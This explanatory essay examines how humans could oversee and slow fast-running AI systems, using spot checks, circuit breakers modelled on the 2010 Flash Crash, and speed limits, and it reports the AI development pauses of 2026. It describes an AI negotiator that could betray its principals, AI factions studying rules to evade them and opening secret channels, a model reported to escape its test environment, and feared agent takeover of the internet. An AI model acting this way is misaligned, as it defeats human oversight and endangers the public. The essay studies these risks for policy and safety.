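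Delegating, deciding in advance and slowing the machines could each help, but people would have to prepare while events still moved at a human pace. They would need to test the AI assistants they planned to delegate to, write the rules, or persuade rival developers to slow down together.

### What AI assistants can speed up

Suppose a government needs 30 days to make a decision, 15 for one-day steps of its own and 15 for a legally required notice period. If AI assistants take over ten of the steps, such as monitoring, analysis and drafting, and finish them in minutes, the cycle falls to 20 days. The government can then complete four decisions in an 80-day window instead of two. If parliament also waives the notice period, the cycle falls to five days and the number of decisions rises to sixteen. In this example, changing the law adds far more decisions than the assistants did.

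The five remaining steps require people to agree. An assistant could draft twenty versions of a treaty overnight, but ministers still have to read one, legislators have to vote on it, and the public has to accept the result as legitimate. Sandberg thinks governments can speed up the parts of their work that consist of processing information or applying well-defined rules, and he expects this to work best for routine matters. He sees a risk of "algocracy", opaque decision-making by algorithm that has little legitimacy. He also sees a risk that institutions will come to favour problems that fast routines can handle and neglect those that need judgement.

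Even a five-day cycle is slow for dealing with fast factions. At k = 1,000, the government's information would be almost 14 subjective years old when it acted. If alliances among the factions last ten subjective years on average, a given alliance has only a 25% chance of still existing by then.

The government could do better by giving an AI negotiator a standing instruction, such as to offer support to whichever faction the other two have isolated. The negotiator would check which faction that was when it made the offer. People would choose the aim, which changes much more slowly than the alliances.

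### Can people check a delegate that works faster than they do?

An AI negotiator at k = 1,000 does eleven months of work in an eight-hour night, and the official in charge learns what it did the next morning. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another who can't see everything the first does. Sandberg, citing Bostrom, calls the AI version "doubly hard".

Suppose the negotiator makes one decision per subjective day, which is a thousand per calendar day. An official who spends ten minutes on each can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If ten of the thousand are bad, a random sample of 48 has a 39% chance of including at least one. If the negotiator keeps making bad decisions at that rate, the official has about a 97% chance of finding one within seven days.

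So spot checks work fairly well against recurring honest mistakes. They are much weaker against a single betrayal, such as giving one faction control of the electricity grid. That decision has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, and the official might be unable to reverse it even after finding it. The negotiator might also favour one side without anyone having corrupted it. If it ran on the same model as one of the factions, it could share that faction's habits of thought.

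A government could limit the damage by restricting what the negotiator may do alone. It might allow drafts and small, reversible promises, but require a human signature for anything that transfers chips, electricity or legal authority. Sandberg notes that many human systems have layers that change at different speeds, such as a slow constitution beneath faster laws, policies and fashions. This works as long as people in the slower layers can observe and control the faster ones. He suggests that a breakdown in this oversight may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators didn't understand the new financial instruments.

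In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building and testing AI tools for deal-making and decision advice now, so that they are widely used before events speed up. They also want governments to remove rules that make advanced AI needlessly hard to use. Early use partly answers the worry about unreliable delegates, since officials can compare a tool's advice with what happens while they still have time. But a good record in ordinary times is weak evidence of how a delegate would behave when a faction had something to offer it.

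MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can't leave every problem to future AI. Some problems will arrive before people have AI systems they can trust to handle them, and some solutions are feasible only early on. One of their examples is an agreement to share power, which is presumably easier to reach before anyone knows who will end up with most of it.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

People can also deliberate long before an event and let a machine apply their decision when the event comes. Sandberg gives the example of Japan's earthquake warning system, which stops trains before the shock wave reaches them. Similarly, a car's airbag unit determines whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, which is too fast for any driver to decide anything, using criteria that engineers set years earlier.

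Advance plans matter most when an AI transition is neither slow nor fast, an intermediate case that Sandberg attributes to Bostrom. People then lack the time to deliberate carefully, but they can still start "cached" actions, which they have already planned.

The 2010 stock market Flash Crash is a well-documented test of such a plan. According to the official report by the SEC, the US securities regulator, and its futures counterpart, the main share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon. They then fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Much of the selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. The timeline below combines FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* with a passage of the official report that Kevin Drum reproduced for Mother Jones.

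| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 to 2:45 | A fund manager's program sells about 35,000 E-Mini contracts |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule at the exchange stops E-Mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling, after continuing while prices rose |

Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers (those trading for investment rather than for a quick resale) sold about 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers took only about 50,000. Drum (2010) remarked that such things weren't "even happening at human speeds anymore". A person could barely have read a warning during the five-second pause, but Sandberg reports that by 2010 some programs could trade in under ten milliseconds, so a program that fast could have acted 500 times.

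The exchange's owner, CME Group, credited its rule with helping the recovery. It pointed out in testimony that the E-Mini stopped falling when the pause began, while the stock market, which had no such rule, kept falling steeply. The comparison is fairly persuasive because the two markets had moved almost in step until then. But it is a single event, and the company was defending its own system.

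### What a trigger leaves out

Sandberg warns that a circuit breaker stops only the events its designers described, so it can create a false sense of security. On 6 May, the pause covered a futures contract but not the shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that many trading firms held back from the stock market because their systems had crossed safety thresholds. Their combined caution left too few buyers and sellers, and some shares traded for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000.

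Something similar could happen if several AI companies each planned to shut down their systems at the first sign of trouble. If only one then kept its systems running, it would have no rivals to restrain it.

Regulators closed part of the gap within weeks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock covered by the new rules whose price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. The current system sets a band around each share's recent price. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a quote that reaches the far edge of the band starts a 15-second countdown. If nobody accepts or cancels the quote in that time, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The regulators could improve their rules because the market survived the failure of the old ones, but a government that lost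 control of its AI systems might not get the chance to improve its own.

A good trigger must respond in every case that calls for a halt and in no others. Sandberg adds that it needs good data, and that stock market triggers based on volume and value could miss subtler signs of danger. Speed makes false alarms more frequent in calendar time. Suppose a rule gives one false alarm in every 10,000 subjective days, or about 27 subjective years. At k = 1,000, it would halt everything without cause every ten calendar days, and officials would probably loosen it or switch it off.

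AI factions could also study a published rule to find ways round it. If a government revised its rules once a year, factions at k = 1,000 would have a thousand subjective years to study each version. Rules triggered by physical conditions are probably the hardest to evade. If a rule cut power to a data centre whenever inspectors lost access to it, nobody would have to interpret what the factions were saying to one another, but people would still need to control the switch.

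### Slower thinking and longer windows

If a political order lasts a set number of subjective years, halving k doubles the calendar time people have. If construction or an outside shock determines when it ends, lowering k adds little or no time, but less happens between one human decision and the next.

The table compares an order that lasts 220 subjective years with a shift in power that needs ten subjective years of design and two calendar years of construction. The last column gives the chance that an alliance with an average life of ten subjective years outlasts a 30-day human decision.

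| k | Calendar life of the order | Time until the shift in power | Chance that the alliance still exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 days | 2 years 4 days | 0.03% |
| 500 | 161 days | 2 years 7 days | 1.6% |
| 100 | 2.2 years | 2 years 37 days | 44% |
| 20 | 11 years | 2.5 years | 85% |

Halving k from 1,000 to 500 gives people 80 more days before the order collapses, but their information is still nearly worthless after 30 days. To make 30-day decisions useful, they would have to slow the factions roughly tenfold or more.

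Sandberg doubts that governments can control the growth of technology in general, but thinks they can certainly impose speed limits, such as delays on stock exchanges that discourage high-frequency trading. A similar rule for AI factions might delay every message between them by an hour. Two factions could then complete at most 960 exchanges of offer and reply in 80 days. The rule would slow their bargaining but not their private planning, and the factions would have a strong motive to open a secret channel. A limit on k itself would have to bind every faction, because slowing only one would give its rivals more time to out-plan it.

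Running AI systems more slowly is different from developing them more slowly. A company can postpone its next model while its existing ones run at full speed, which leaves k unchanged but gives people more time before they face more capable systems. The pauses of 2026 were mainly of this kind.

### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The Indian Express's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that training of GPT-6 Astra stopped for a little over two weeks, and that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold afterwards. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that by 11 September OpenAI's chief executive,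 Sam Altman, had discussed at a staff meeting a voluntary pause that would include rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach.

The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that gave the debate its name. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face and worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and that researchers would use the time to make AI systems safer. The essay links to a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

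Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not ask companies to stop training models. An open letter in 2023 had called for a pause of at least six months, but he thought the idea made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported his new essay. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

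Both companies went further on 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay. It will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the postponement, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

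On the same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. He suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic adopted.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the plans differ mainly in who decides. Amodei would rely on law, while OpenAI would rely on an agreement among companies and doesn't specify who would check compliance. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next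 word, but its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

Governments have been more willing to accept monitoring than a slower pace. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents. Legislation takes longer. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree.

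### How many decisions would a delay make room for?

The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have modelled how long some of these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to the rule throughout. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days. The last column of the table shows how many 30-day human decisions would fit into each delay.

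| Measure | Estimated or intended delay | 30-day decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days | Less than 1 |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks | Less than 1 |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months | 2 to 5 |
| Amodei's aim | 1 to 2 years | 12 to 24 |

The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The figures for the longer waiting period are also based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the effect of the training delay. But the effect is small because a company can keep doing research while it waits. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing, and that Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time.

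A waiting period should gain more time as AI does more of the research. The Straits Times reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. If that is right, even a complete ban on using AI in the company's research would at most double the calendar time a given amount of progress takes. If AI made research ten times as fast, the same ban would make that progress take ten times as long.

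### The case against slowing

A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and it may not know whether they are slowing too. The Straits Times links Anthropic's choice of 14 days to pressure from investors. Sandberg cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several teams race to build transformative AI and safety work slows them down. In the model, the race tends to produce unsafe AI, and the danger increases when the teams can see one another's progress. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity scores. Doing so might help to enforce a binding agreement, but without one it could make the race worse.

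Countries face the same problem. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei himself considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

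Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He thinks learning to build superintelligent AI safely will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

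Much of the disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Companies in democracies might be able to slow down by themselves if a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, but they would need China's cooperation if the work takes ten years.

Slowing AI could also delay cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Waiting can also be dangerous. Sandberg, following Bostrom, distinguishes the risk of remaining in a dangerous state, which accumulates with time, from the risk of a transition out of it, which preparation can reduce. Suppose that building superintelligent AI now carries a 20% risk of disaster, and that each year of waiting carries a 2% risk from other causes. If two years of preparation cut the first risk to 10%, the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to about 86%. If they cut it only to 17%, the chance falls slightly below 80%.

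When AI factions already exist, the danger of waiting depends on how fast they run. Suppose three factions at k = 1,000 are as unstable per subjective year as past empires, and people delay the next generation of models by 60 days. The factions would go through 164 subjective years in that time, and the balance among them would have about a 53% chance of collapsing before the new models arrive. If people also slowed the factions to k = 20 for those 60 days, the chance would be about 1.5%.
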